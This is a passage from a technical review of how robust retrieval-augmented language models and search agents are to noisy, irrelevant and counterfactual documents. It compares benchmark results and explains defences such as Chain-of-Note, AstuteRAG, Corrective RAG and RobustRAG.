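| RARE (Zeng and colleagues) | 48,322 | "lexical similar", without the answer | none | none |
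| PRGB (Tan and colleagues) | 3,887 English, 3,387 Chinese | "moderate" and "hard" | "weak" | none |

The names for document types can mislead readers comparing papers. "Supportive" documents in NoiserBench don't support the answer. "Distracting" means false in Magic Mushroom but noisy in the work of Cuconasu and colleagues.

Some categories don't fit the three-way split. Magic Mushroom has a fourth kind, "low quality", which covers on-topic passages with false details as well as thin or badly formatted text. NoiserBench has seven kinds, and the four outside the split are stray links and code, strings of random words, spelling errors, and questions with a false premise. A false premise is a defect of the question rather than of any document.

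RGB, the oldest of the five benchmarks, divides robustness into four abilities: finding the answer among noisy documents, declining to answer when no document contains it, combining facts from several documents, and noticing false statements. Researchers still use it; for example, *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (2026) chose it as the only benchmark designed to test all four.

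### Noisy documents beside a gold one

Models answer fairly well despite noisy documents as long as the answer is somewhere in the prompt. In the 2023 tests by Chen and colleagues, ChatGPT answered 96.3% of the English questions correctly when all five documents contained the answer, 90.0% when two did and 76.0% when only one did. The weaker ChatGLM2-6B's accuracy fell from 91.3% to 57.3% across the same conditions.

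Many of the errors came from documents that were closely related to the question but did not answer it. When asked for the name of Apple's headset, a model used earlier speculation about an "Apple Reality Pro" instead of a report that named the Vision Pro. When asked for Tesla's revenue, it gave only the revenue from cars.

Two-part questions were harder. The best English score was 60% with no noisy documents and 43% when two of the five documents were noisy. Chen and colleagues suggest that the documents for one half of the question act as noise for the other half. Newer models still score lower when they have to combine facts than when they have to find one. In the English tests of Tan and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.9% on finding one fact and 85.3% on combining several, while Qwen2.5-7B scored 81.9% and 56.8%.

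Noisy documents also lower scores more when they resemble the evidence. Tan and colleagues kept the number of bad documents at five and varied their difficulty. On the Chinese questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 95.3% when the bad documents were about unrelated entities and 80.8% when most were about entities closely related to the one in the question. The larger Qwen2.5-72B fell only from 95.6% to 92.9%. The differences on the English questions were smaller, at 4.3 points for the 7B model and 1.7 for the 72B model.

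Zhang and colleagues give the fullest picture of what happens as the noise ratio rises. They always supply ten documents and draw the bad ones from all four of their kinds. These are correctness scores for plain RAG on single-step questions, in percent:

| Model | No documents | 0% noise | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8 | 84.1 | 73.9 | 59.9 | 44.9 | 18.0 |
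| Qwen-2.5-7B | 16.3 | 72.7 | 62.9 | 41.6 | 27.5 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54.8 | 81.9 | 75.0 | 68.3 | 58.8 | 28.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 41.2 | 84.3 | 79.8 | 74.2 | 52.2 | 14.2 |

Zhang and colleagues identify 50% as a critical threshold, after which correctness collapses. This fits the small models. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, loses 10 points over the first half of the range and 56 over the second. But Qwen-2.5-72B loses only about 6 points between 50% and 70%, and all four models fall most steeply at the end of the range, when the last gold document disappears.

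At 90% noise, when only one document in ten is gold, every model in the table still does better than with no documents. Retrieval is harmful here only when none of the documents are gold.

These conditions make the test easier at low noise ratios, where the model reads the answer many times because the ten gold documents for each question are GPT-4's rewrites of the same evidence. They also make the test harder, because about 10 of every 31 planted documents are counterfactual. On average, false versions of the evidence start to outnumber true ones at a noise ratio of about 76%. When Zhang and colleagues planted one kind of document at a time, the severe drop did not occur until about 90% noise, except with counterfactual documents. Counterfactual documents therefore explain much of the "noise" curve.

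The multi-step results look even better, perhaps too good. Llama-3.1-70B scored 91% to 92% at noise ratios up to 60%. At 100%, with no gold documents left, it still scored 65.9%, well above its closed-book score of 47.7%. Fewer refusals explain only part of this gap, since the refusal rate fell by 9 points while correctness rose by 18.

Some of the planted documents probably still contain useful evidence. For multi-step questions, GPT-4 makes counterfactual documents from a prompt to change the meaning of a gold passage. The prompt doesn't include the question or the answer, so GPT-4 may change some other detail and leave the needed fact in place.

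### Counterfactual documents

False documents do much more damage. Chen and colleagues tested their effect by having ChatGPT produce questions that it could already answer. It got 89% of the English questions right without documents and 9% right with documents that stated a false answer. The researchers had warned it that documents might contain errors and told it to report any it found, but it did so in only 8% of cases.

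Counterfactual documents can mislead a model even when the prompt also contains a gold document. In tests by Wu and colleagues, Llama-3-8B averaged 86.6% with gold evidence alone and 45.6% when counterfactual documents were added, below its closed-book score of 51.6%. Qwen2-7B fell from 86.5% to 34.0%, also below its closed-book score of 43.0%.

The multiple-choice format may exaggerate the damage. Each question has four options: the correct answer, two false ones and "Uncertain". Choosing "Uncertain" when two documents contradict each other is arguably a good response, but it scores the same as choosing a false answer.

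Counterfactual documents do much more harm than other kinds of noise, so a noise ratio is of little use without a breakdown by kind. Zhang and colleagues built two mixtures that were both 70% noise. Llama-3.1-8B with plain RAG scored 46.8% when counterfactual documents made up 30% of the total and 75.2% when they made up 10%. That 28-point gap is larger than the gap between 0% and 70% noise in the table above.

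Tu and colleagues ran a preliminary test of plain RAG before building their own defence. They used 1,000 questions each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and TriviaQA, and two small models. The scores are average EM, in percent:

| Planted documents | Llama-3.2-3B, τ = 0.4 | Llama-3.2-3B, τ = 1 | Qwen2.5-3B, τ = 0.4 | Qwen2.5-3B, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 38.2 | 16.9 | 36.1 | 15.9 |
| Irrelevant | 38.3 | 7.1 | 36.4 | 12.4 |
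| Counterfactual | 32.8 | 9.0 | 30.4 | 8.9 |

Llama scored 43.8% with the original documents and 26.5% with none, while Qwen scored 41.8% and 20.8%. Tu and colleagues conclude that counterfactual documents do the most harm. This is clear for both models at τ = 0.4, but there is one exception at τ = 1, where Llama did worst with irrelevant documents.

### Can irrelevant documents help?

That exception is strange because a random passage contains no plausible wrong answer, yet random passages cut Llama's score from 26.5% closed-book to 7.1%. The likely cause is the instruction to answer "based on the given document". A model that follows this literally will not use what it learned in training. In one of Tu and colleagues' examples, the model was given passages about a baseball pitcher and farming in Paraguay, and it answered "Neither" when asked which of two airports is closer to its city's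 business district.

Wu and colleagues found the opposite effect. When they added irrelevant documents to gold evidence, Llama-3-8B rose from 86.6% to 88.7%, and Qwen2-7B was practically unchanged. Strings of random words raised the scores more, to 89.9% for Llama-3-8B and 88.1% for Qwen2-7B. Wu and colleagues call this "beneficial noise". Cuconasu and colleagues had earlier reported a benefit from random documents.

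The gains are statistically significant but small for most models. Wu and colleagues report that random words raised accuracy on the RGB questions by an average of 7.5 points across eight models. Most of that comes from Llama-2-13B, which rose from 29.3% to 72.3%. The other seven gained an average of 2.4 points. Before the random words were added, Llama-2-13B scored far below every other model even though it had the gold evidence, so it may have been struggling with the answer format, and the extra text may somehow have fixed that.

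The proposed explanation is that such noise leads to clearer reasoning, tidier answers and more confidence in the gold document. Wu and colleagues' manual comparison of outputs supports this only weakly. On average, they found clearer reasoning with the noise in 37 of 100 cases, clearer reasoning without it in 31, and no real difference in the rest.

The two results are compatible because the tests differ in what they leave in the prompt. Wu and colleagues keep the gold document, and a model can easily ignore text unrelated to the question. Tu and colleagues remove all the original evidence at τ = 1. Zhang and colleagues' result falls between the two, with irrelevant documents the least harmful of their four kinds. This evidence does not justify adding random words to a working system, because there is no guarantee that a real system has retrieved a gold document.

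### When no document contains the answer

Models have been poor at declining to answer since the early benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues supplied only noisy documents, the best refusal rate on English questions was 45% if ChatGPT judged which responses were refusals, and 31% if only the exact phrase required by the instructions counted.

Models differ greatly in how often they decline to answer. Given only bad documents, Llama-3.1-8B declined 5.9% of Zhang and colleagues' single-step questions, and Qwen-2.5-7B declined 45.2%. Llama had higher correctness, 18.0% to 7.4%, but it also gave wrong answers to roughly three quarters of the questions, compared with about half for Qwen. Qwen would score higher under a rule that penalises wrong answers. However, it also declined 13.8% of questions when all ten documents were gold.

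Zeng and colleagues include refusals in their definition of robustness. A model that knows the answer without documents should give it whatever it reads. If it doesn't know the answer, it should answer correctly when the documents contain the answer and reply "no such info" when they don't. By this standard, nine models scored between 0.36 and 0.51 when the documents changed, and between 0.55 and 0.65 when the wording of the question changed. In their summary, Zeng and colleagues call documents the weakest point for every model, although two of the nine did worse on a separate test with real retrieval. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the question tests always include the gold passage, while some of the document tests remove the answer.

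Another problem is that the prompt can conflict with the scoring rule. It tells the model to answer strictly from the documents and to reply "no such info" if they are unrelated to the question. If a model knows a company's revenue but reads a passage with the figure deleted, the scoring rule requires the figure, but a model that follows the prompt will decline and lose the point. This may not happen often, since the questions come from specialised and fairly recent reports, but it will happen more as newer models learn those reports in training.

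## Do models fail as badly on documents that a real search returns?

Models usually fail less badly on documents that a real search returns, as long as the search covers a well-maintained collection such as Wikipedia. Tests with planted defects measure how much harm a bad document can do, but not how often a search will return one. Tests of natural retrieval use the retriever's results unchanged, so the outcome depends heavily on the collection it searches.

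### Eleven models on ordinary retrieval

Cao and colleagues ran a broad test of this kind on 1,891 questions. They took 500 each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, which contains questions people typed into Bing. Another 200 came from WixQA, whose customer-support questions need long answers, and 191 from SciFact-Open, where the model judges whether research supports a scientific claim.

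Two retrievers, BM25 and a dense one, supplied between 5 and 100 documents per question. The researchers tested the documents in the retriever's order, in the reverse of that order, and in an order set by a reranker. The 11 models came from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5, Gemini 2.5, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families.

Every model scored above 75% on each of the three robustness measures. The GPT models did best overall, although GPT-5-mini beat GPT-5 on MS MARCO.

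A score of 75% is easier to reach than it sounds. A model that can answer half the questions without documents would still have a no-degradation rate of 75% if the documents made it get half of those questions wrong. With right-or-wrong scoring, an order robustness of 75% would mean that reordering the same documents changed the result in about 27% of cases. All 11 models scored above 75%, but that does not show that retrieval is safe.

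Document order greatly affected the accuracy of some older models. When Cuconasu and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B one gold document and 18 noisy ones, it answered 38% of questions correctly if the gold document came last, next to the question, compared with 23% if it came first and 18% if it was in the middle.

Long answers were much less robust than short ones. In a check on 50 WixQA questions, size robustness was only about 47%, whether the score counted shared word pairs or facts. This is partly because long answers get graded scores, which rarely tie. If the scores at the six sizes were random numbers without ties, a system would pass 29% of the checks (the average of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6), which is not far below the WixQA result.

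### Reasoning, draft answers and tool calls

Cao and colleagues also tested the effect of the reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer. Switching it off, or turning it down as far as possible, made the GPT and Qwen models noticeably less accurate and less robust. A decline was expected on the multi-step questions in HotpotQA, but robustness also fell on the simpler questions in Natural Questions and MS MARCO.

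In another condition, the model first answered without documents and was then given that draft along with the documents. This made most models slightly more robust, probably because the draft kept their answers stable, but it also made them less likely to use the documents. The highest accuracy reached across document counts fell for every model family except Claude, and Llama-3.3-70B's average accuracy fell sharply.

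A model can also receive documents by calling a search tool. When Cao and colleagues forced the call, Claude models improved consistently, and most models got their best combined score for robustness and accuracy. When the call was optional, GPT and Qwen models became less accurate and less robust. Claude and Gemini models still searched more than 99% of the time, but Qwen-4B searched 87% of the time and GPT-5 only 33%. Skipping the search should not lower robustness by itself, because the model then gives roughly its closed-book answer. The researchers suspect that the tool description in the prompt makes the answers vary.

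They estimate that perfect robustness to document count would add 8 points of accuracy for GPT-5 and 15 for Qwen-4B, which would bring Qwen-4B close to GPT-5. For each question, they kept the best answer the model had given at any document count up to that point, in any document order. At 100 documents, that means checking 18 attempts against the correct answer and keeping the best. A model whose answers varied at random would also gain from this, so a real defence would probably recover only part of the estimated gain.

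### A search through Reddit

Retrieval did worse in *Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), which comes from a different team than RARE. The paper introduces RAGuard, a dataset of 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates, with verdicts from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. For each claim, the team used a Google search to collect up to ten Reddit posts. The system under test retrieves from all 16,331 posts and decides whether the claim is true or false.

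To label the posts, the team had GPT-4 judge each claim after reading one post. A post counted as supporting if GPT-4 reached the right verdict, misleading if it reached the wrong one, and irrelevant if the post did not help it reach either. By this method, 16.4% of the posts were supporting, 11.1% misleading and 72.5% irrelevant.

These are the accuracy scores, in percent:

| Model | No documents | Top 1 | Top 5 | One misleading post |
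|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61.1 | 56.7 | 57.6 | 30.6 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.3 | 64.8 | 65.9 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5 | 70.1 | 68.6 | 37.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.5 | 59.4 | 61.4 | 36.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.0 | 59.1 | 58.9 | 28.2 |

Every model did worse with retrieved posts than without them, by 1.1 to 5.9 points, though the smallest loss could be sampling error. Retrieving five posts instead of one raised the share of claims with at least one misleading post from 21.3% to 44.8%, yet three of the five models did slightly better with five posts than with one.

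The labelling method partly guarantees the dramatic result in the last column, because a post counts as misleading only if it led GPT-4 to the wrong verdict. The column also covers only claims that have such a post, while the closed-book score covers all claims. A misleading post can also be accurate. In one of the paper's examples, the post gives correct job figures for 2024, but the claim is about the 2000s.

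Zeng and colleagues also gave the models each claim's own posts, one at a time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 51.2%, about the same as a coin flip. Misleading posts are too rare to explain this. If Claude was right on 90% of the supporting posts, it must have been right on only about 45% of the irrelevant ones. The scoring method may partly explain the low result, because it counted any reply other than a permitted verdict as wrong, even a sensible refusal to judge a claim from an irrelevant post.

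### How both results can hold

The two tests use very different collections. Cao and colleagues' retrievers search Wikipedia, help-centre articles, research abstracts and web passages, which usually contain useful evidence and probably few deliberate falsehoods. In RAGuard, only 36.1% of claims have a supporting post and 29.8% have a misleading one, so retrieval can add little and may well do harm.

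The measures also differ, because Zeng and colleagues report average accuracy, whereas the no-degradation rate ignores gains. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 5.9 points of accuracy when given five posts. If the posts fixed 5% of its answers, they must have spoiled 10.9%, which gives a no-degradation rate of 89%. For the rate to fall below 75%, the posts would have had to spoil more than 25% of the answers and fix more than 19%. A system could therefore do worse than closed-book on RAGuard and still have a no-degradation rate well above 75%.

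RAGuard's models are also about a generation older, from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones might handle Reddit posts better. Still, Cao and colleagues' result is the better guide for a company that searches its own checked documents, while RAGuard is closer to a system that searches public discussion of disputed claims.

### Near misses and random documents

A retriever's mistakes are not random, because the wrong documents that reach the top are often the ones that look most like an answer. Cuconasu and colleagues showed in 2024 how much this matters. They gave Llama-2-7B a gold document next to the question and added either high-ranked documents without the answer or random ones. Accuracy, in percent:

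| Added documents | 0 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked, without the answer | 56.4 | 42.8 | 38.0 | 37.2 | 41.2 |
| Random | 56.4 | 48.6 | 52.2 | 55.8 | 58.6 |

The likely reason is that a near miss offers a wrong answer of the right type. In one example, the question was who owned the Millennium Falcon, a spaceship in *Star Wars*, before Han Solo. The gold document names Lando Calrissian, but two near misses discuss the ship's ownership and Han Solo, and the model answered "Han Solo". Its attention weights, which show how strongly it drew on each document, were highest for one of the near misses. But this is only one example, and the model made the same mistake when given only the gold document.

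A better retriever doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Cuconasu and colleagues tried one trained to tell answers from near misses. A single wrong document from it lowered accuracy to 40.7%, slightly worse than the 42.8% in the table, possibly because the mistakes that remain after such training are the most convincing ones.

The paper became better known for its claim that random documents can help. With four retrieved documents and no guarantee of a gold one, adding 15 random documents raised accuracy from 18.7% to 25.3%. This gain of 6.6 percentage points is the "35%" improvement in the paper's abstract, which is a relative figure. Cuconasu and colleagues speculated that the extra text stops the model's attention from narrowing too far.

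*The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026) reproduced both results, then changed the test conditions and found a simpler explanation. The original prompt told the model to answer in at most five tokens or decline with "NO-RES", and the software cut off every reply after 15 tokens. Many wrong answers were cut-off sentences or needless refusals, and in some set-ups these were more common when the prompt contained only the gold document. Llama-3-8B scored 68.7% with 12 random documents added but 14.6% with the gold document alone, because in the latter case it often produced a blank to fill in instead of an answer.

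Mazuryk and colleagues then used a simpler instruction, the chat format the models were trained on and a limit of 100 tokens. All five models scored between 81% and 87% with the gold document alone, and adding 14 random documents lowered their scores by 0.2 to 2.6 points. With a different instruction, Qwen2.5-7B still gained 2.2 points from random documents. These results also make it more likely that a formatting problem explains Llama-2-13B's large gain from random words in Wu and colleagues' tests.

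The extended experiments cover only random documents, so they don't show whether near misses do less harm under the better conditions. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models that reason before answering. On MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.3% with clean input, 85.0% with a random document and 37.4% with a distracting text written for the question. The open model gpt-oss-120b scored 85.0%, 74.0% and 64.3% with the same three inputs. A language model wrote the distracting texts, so they may be more misleading than typical search results.

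The typical drop is smaller than the paper's headline figure of up to 80%. That figure compares harmonic means over 11 datasets, and one very low score can pull a harmonic mean down sharply. For the model with the 80% drop, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, the ordinary average fell from 48.5 to 26.8, a drop of 45%.

Lee and colleagues also found that accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer when distracting text is present. This could be consistent with Cao and colleagues' finding that switching reasoning off does harm, because some reasoning can help even if very long reasoning goes wrong. Harder questions may also produce both longer reasoning and more errors.

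### When the wording of the question changes

Users misspell words and phrase the same question in different ways, which can change what the retriever finds. The RARE benchmark always supplies the gold passage with a reworded question, but a real retriever can miss that passage because of the rewording.

Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, tested the retriever and the generator separately. They made questions more formal, vaguer or longer, or put typing errors in 10% or 25% of the words. The two kinds of retriever had different weaknesses:

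- **Sparse retrievers** coped better with typing errors but worse with padding. A misspelled word no longer matches, but the others still do, whereas every superfluous word can match the wrong passages.
- **Dense retrievers** coped better with padding but worse with typing errors.

A more formal tone made the least difference to both. Typing errors also hurt the generators when they had no documents, but they mostly recovered when given the correct documents, especially at the 10% level. This suggests that much of the damage from typing errors can come from the search. Vaguer wording lowered the generators' scores even with the correct documents.

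Rewording a question can also change whether a system searches at all, if the system makes that decision itself. Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026), in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, tested two such methods. One triggers a search when the model's word probabilities suggest it is unsure, and the other lets the model write search queries as it reasons. When people rewrote questions without changing their meaning, the decision to search changed in up to 55% of cases for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

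In the same group's tests of QwQ-32B on the multi-step questions of 2WikiMultihopQA, accuracy was 63.4% with the original wording and 50.6% with spelling errors. The errors were severe, as in "Who is ght childer ar the directer of filme Mukhyamantri", so the drop overstates the effect of an occasional typo. But ordinary human rewrites also reduced accuracy with a dense retriever, from 59.2% to 43.4%, slightly lower than with the spelling errors.

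Jang and colleagues traced part of the loss to searches that drift away from the original question. In one example, a person rewrote a question about which of two films had the older director. The system's first two searches were almost the same as those for the original wording. By the fourth, it was searching for the Korean director of *Harvest: 3,000 Years*, an Ethiopian film, and no longer retrieved any useful evidence.

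### Search agents

A search agent searches repeatedly, choosing each query based on what it has read. It can therefore correct a bad search, but it also has more chances to find something misleading. In *RouteDRAG*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared an agent with a single retrieval step on two sets of questions about long documents. On one set, the agent fixed 3.1% of the answers and spoiled 2.1%, raising accuracy by 1.0 point. On the other, it fixed 6.7% and spoiled 3.6%, a gain of 3.1 points.

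Most other tests of agents plant the bad documents, so they measure how agents react to those documents but not how often agents encounter them. In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) replaced the search engine with a language model that writes one document per query. Each document has a set chance of being irrelevant, false or from a dubious-looking source. They tested 12 systems on HotpotQA and on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard questions that usually take many searches.

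False documents were harder for some agents to reject than irrelevant ones. DR-Tulu, an open research agent, answered 33.8% of questions wrongly when every document was irrelevant and 59.1% when every document was false. Dubious sources had little effect on several open agents. Search-R1's accuracy, for example, stayed between 78% and 80% even when every page came from a site on a list of fake and misleading sites.

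The agents built on GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano more often declined to answer or kept searching until they ran out of tool calls. They could also answer from memory. When given only false documents, one version of GPT-5-mini still answered 60% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, while scores on BrowseComp-Plus fell almost to zero. Rousseau and colleagues therefore advise against using HotpotQA to test search agents without a closed-book score for comparison.

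True documents can mislead agents as well. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) adds documents to the search results that contain accurate evidence about a similar question. Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 points across 12 combinations of model and benchmark, but the size of the drop varied widely between models. On one benchmark, Tongyi Deep Research fell from 69.3% to 52.0% and Gemini 3 Flash from 74.3% to 71.0%. Snippets of the added documents appeared in both models' search results in all 100 runs examined. Tongyi opened at least one of the documents in 74 runs and Gemini in only 2, so Gemini's drop may have been smaller because it is more selective about what it reads.

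The largest drops come from *DRNOISE* (2026), which includes several models released in 2026. Each of its 100 tasks has an answer that the agent must piece together from business records, such as which supplier held a safety certificate and delivered on time. No single record states the answer. The researchers then add one ordinary-looking document that states a false answer outright and leave all the records in place. Accuracy, in percent:

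| Model | Without the false document | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3 | 26.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7 | 1.0 |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7 | 15.7 |

The agents had shown that they could find the right answers, but they tended to search less when they adopted the false one. The test is deliberately severe. Finding the false answer takes one search while finding the true one takes several, and the companies are invented, so the model's memory is little help. The size of the drop also depends on the software around the model. For GPT-5.4, the drop was 48 points instead of 66 in a different agent framework, MiroFlow.

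## How do prompting and filtering defences work?

Besides prompting and filtering, a few methods protect the model by skipping the search when the model already seems to know the answer. The best-known methods date from 2023 and 2024, so their papers report results for older models such as Llama-2, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Suppose the retriever returns these five documents for the Pink Floyd question:

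| Document | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | "Time" is on *The Dark Side of the Moon* (true) |
| 3 | A general overview of the band that doesn't mention the song |
| 4 and 5 | "Time" is on *Wish You Were Here* (false) |

Two documents support each album, so choosing between the albums takes something other than a document count. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing defences by whether they rely on the model's own judgement, its stored knowledge, or agreement among the documents. The walk-throughs below follow each method's procedure, but the outputs are invented.

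### Chain-of-Note: a note on each document

In *Chain-of-Note*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had the model write notes on the documents before answering. They prompt it to summarise the documents, discuss how relevant they are to the question, and answer from the relevant ones, or without the documents if none are relevant. This takes one long model call.

For the Pink Floyd question, the notes would record that documents 1 and 2 name *The Dark Side of the Moon*, document 3 names no album, and documents 4 and 5 name *Wish You Were Here*. The model can then set document 3 aside. But it is prompted to judge only whether a passage is relevant, not whether it is true, and documents 4 and 5 are relevant. Writing down the contradiction may lead the model to draw on what it learned in training, but the prompt includes no instructions for choosing between the two albums.

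The method is better suited to passages that are related to the question but don't answer it. In one example from the paper, the question is when the United States last hosted the Summer Olympics, and a retrieved passage describes Chicago's bid for the 2016 games. The model answered "2016" without notes. When it took notes, it wrote that the passage doesn't include the outcome of the bid, and it correctly answered "1996".

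For the paper's main result, Yu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on notes that GPT-4 wrote for 10,000 questions. When every document was noisy, this model averaged 47.7% EM, compared with 39.7% for Llama-2-7B trained to answer directly. The gain was only 2.7 points when every document was gold.

That result comes from training, and prompting alone helped less. With ordinary retrieval, the notes raised GPT-4's average accuracy from 63.1% to 65.7%, while a plain instruction to think step by step raised it to 64.4%. On TriviaQA, retrieval lowered GPT-4's score from 74.2% to 70.6%, and the notes brought it back up to 74.6%, only slightly above its score without documents.

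The trained model also declined to answer questions about recent news more often. The paper's text gives the increase as more than 10.5 points, but its table shows a rise from 6.1% to 15.0%, or 8.9 points. EM on the same questions fell from 15.6% to 13.7%, so some of the new refusals probably replaced correct answers.

Writing notes increased the trained model's time per question from 0.61 to 12.0 seconds. To avoid this delay, Yu and colleagues trained the model half the time with notes and half without, then asked it only for the answer. That brought the time back to 0.61 seconds, and the model kept most of its robustness.

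### InstructRAG: written reasons for the answer

InstructRAG starts with questions whose answers are already known. Wei, Chen and Meng (2024), in *InstructRAG*, gave a model each question, the retrieved documents and the correct answer. They asked it to identify the useful documents and explain how these lead to the answer. The method then uses the explanations in one of two ways:

- **Examples in the prompt:** the system shows the model two earlier questions with their explanations, leaving out the documents to save space.
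- **Training:** the researchers fine-tune the model to write such an explanation from a question and its documents.

Either way, the model answers a new question in one call by writing out its reasons. Llama-3-8B can both write the explanations and learn from them, so the method doesn't need a stronger teacher model.

For the Pink Floyd question, the model should explain that documents 1 and 2 place the song on *The Dark Side of the Moon* and that the others don't help. The model had the correct answer when it wrote the example explanations, but here it has to choose an answer itself, and it could justify *Wish You Were Here* from documents 4 and 5 just as fluently. The method works only if the model can already identify the reliable documents, or has learned to from the examples.

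Some of the examples are poor. Wei and colleagues checked whether each explanation contained the correct answer. It did for 98% of the training questions that had at least one document with the answer, but only 89% of all training questions. If the training questions have such a document about as often as the test questions do, the rate must be roughly 70% to 80% for questions without one. Wei and colleagues suggest filtering out the bad explanations but leave this to future work.

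The paper's main result is an average relative improvement of 8.3%, or 4.8 points in absolute terms, over the best competing method on five datasets. That figure matches the results for the trained version, whose best trained competitor was always ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers. The version with examples in the prompt gained an average of 2.6 points over a prompt whose examples had plain answers instead of explanations.

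The scoring probably makes the method look better than it is. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer, which a long explanation is more likely to do. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this bias. On Natural Questions, the trained version beat ordinary fine-tuning by 9.1 points under this rule, but by only 4.6 points when GPT-4o judged the answers.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from judging documents. In one test, the model wrote the example explanations without seeing any documents, so they could hardly teach it to tell good documents from bad. The prompt version lost only 0.1 points on one dataset and 0.4 on another, while the trained version lost 1.7 and 2.4. Much of the benefit, at least for the prompt version, seems to come from having the model explain itself.

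### AstuteRAG: adding the model's own knowledge

AstuteRAG gets its tie-breaker from the model's memory. Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Astute RAG*, describe three steps, which take two model calls at the default settings:

1. The model writes a short document of its own that answers the question, or replies "I don't know" if it is unsure.
2. The system adds this document to the retrieved ones and labels each by its source, memory or retrieval. The model puts documents that agree into one group, separates those that conflict and drops those that are irrelevant.
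3. The model proposes an answer for each group, gives it a confidence score, and picks the best-supported answer. This happens in the same call as the grouping.

In the example, a model that remembers the album correctly adds a third document supporting *The Dark Side of the Moon*. This document forms a group with documents 1 and 2, documents 4 and 5 form another, and document 3 is dropped. The first group wins by three documents to two, with support from both the retrieved documents and the model's memory.

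If the model instead writes *Wish You Were Here* from memory, the same procedure strengthens the false answer. If it writes nothing, the tie remains. In the paper's main test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote an average of 0.69 documents per question, so it wrote none for about 31% of questions.

Retrieved documents can also correct the model's memory. Asked who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*, the model wrote Zachary Levi from memory and grouped one retrieved document with that answer. Four other documents named Jason Lee. The model gave Lee 95% confidence and Levi 25%, and it answered correctly. These percentages are just text that the model writes, though, and it can also give a high one to a false answer that several documents support.

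The test used 1,042 questions, each with ten passages from Google searches. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 54.5% without documents, 55.5% with plain RAG and 61.7% with AstuteRAG. The paper's figures on conflicts help explain the gain. For 19.2% of the questions, exactly one of the closed-book answer and the plain RAG answer was right. The closed-book answer was the right one in 47.4% of these cases and the RAG answer in 52.6%, so always trusting the documents is little better than a coin toss. AstuteRAG picked the right answer in about 80% of them. The expected gain over plain RAG is therefore:

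19.2 × (0.80 − 0.526) ≈ 5.3 points

That is most of the observed gain of 6.2 points.

A comparison on Gemini 1.5 Pro suggests that the memory document matters more than the grouping. Plain RAG scored 53.7%. Filtering the retrieved documents raised this to 54.8%, and adding the memory document before filtering raised it to 57.9%. The full method reached 59.2%, but the last 1.3 points could be due to chance. Removing the source labels lowered the score by only 0.6 points.

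When all five documents lacked the answer, Claude with plain RAG scored more than 50 points below its closed-book result, while Claude with AstuteRAG nearly matched that result. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that AstuteRAG depends on a model that reasons and follows instructions well. On Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, AstuteRAG scored 51.3%, and a simpler method that switches between answering with and without documents scored 51.2%.

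### Corrective RAG: grading the documents first

Corrective RAG, which Yan, Gu and colleagues proposed in 2024, puts a small evaluator model between the retriever and the generator. The evaluator scores how relevant each document is to the question. What happens next depends on the scores:

- If at least one document scores high, the system keeps the documents and trims them to their useful parts.
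- If every document scores low, it discards them all and searches the web instead.
- If the scores fall in between, it combines the trimmed documents with web results.

Five documents need five runs of the evaluator, each of which uses much less compute than a run of the generator. The generator then answers in one call. A web search adds more time, partly because the system first has to turn the question into search terms.

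In the example, the evaluator should give document 3 a low score. But it grades relevance, as the retriever does, so documents 4 and 5 should score about as high as documents 1 and 2. Because some documents score high, the system doesn't start the web search that might have broken the tie, and the tie passes to the generator unchanged.

The method should therefore do best when the retriever has failed completely and the web has better documents. It needs an evaluator that identifies bad documents and a web search that returns good ones. The web search can fail too, as the invented hot-dog-eating champion showed. Tu and colleagues also criticise the last step, where an ordinary generator must combine knowledge from different sources. If the generator misses the remaining defects, the whole pipeline fails.

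Tu and colleagues turned off web search when they tested Corrective RAG, so that every method had the same documents. This made the comparison fairer, but Corrective RAG uses web search to replace bad documents, so they tested only the part of the method that trims them.

### RobustRAG: one answer per document

When a model reads all its documents together, one false passage can affect how it reads the others. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) prevent this with RobustRAG. The model answers the question separately for each document, or replies "I don't know" if the document doesn't help, and the system then combines the answers.

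For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a vote among the answers the model gives from each document separately. Free-text answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest". One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. It drops the rare keywords and asks the model to answer the question from the remaining ones, without any documents. With five documents, this takes six model calls, one for each document and one for the final answer. Another version adds up the next-word probabilities that the model computes from each document and uses the totals to choose each word.

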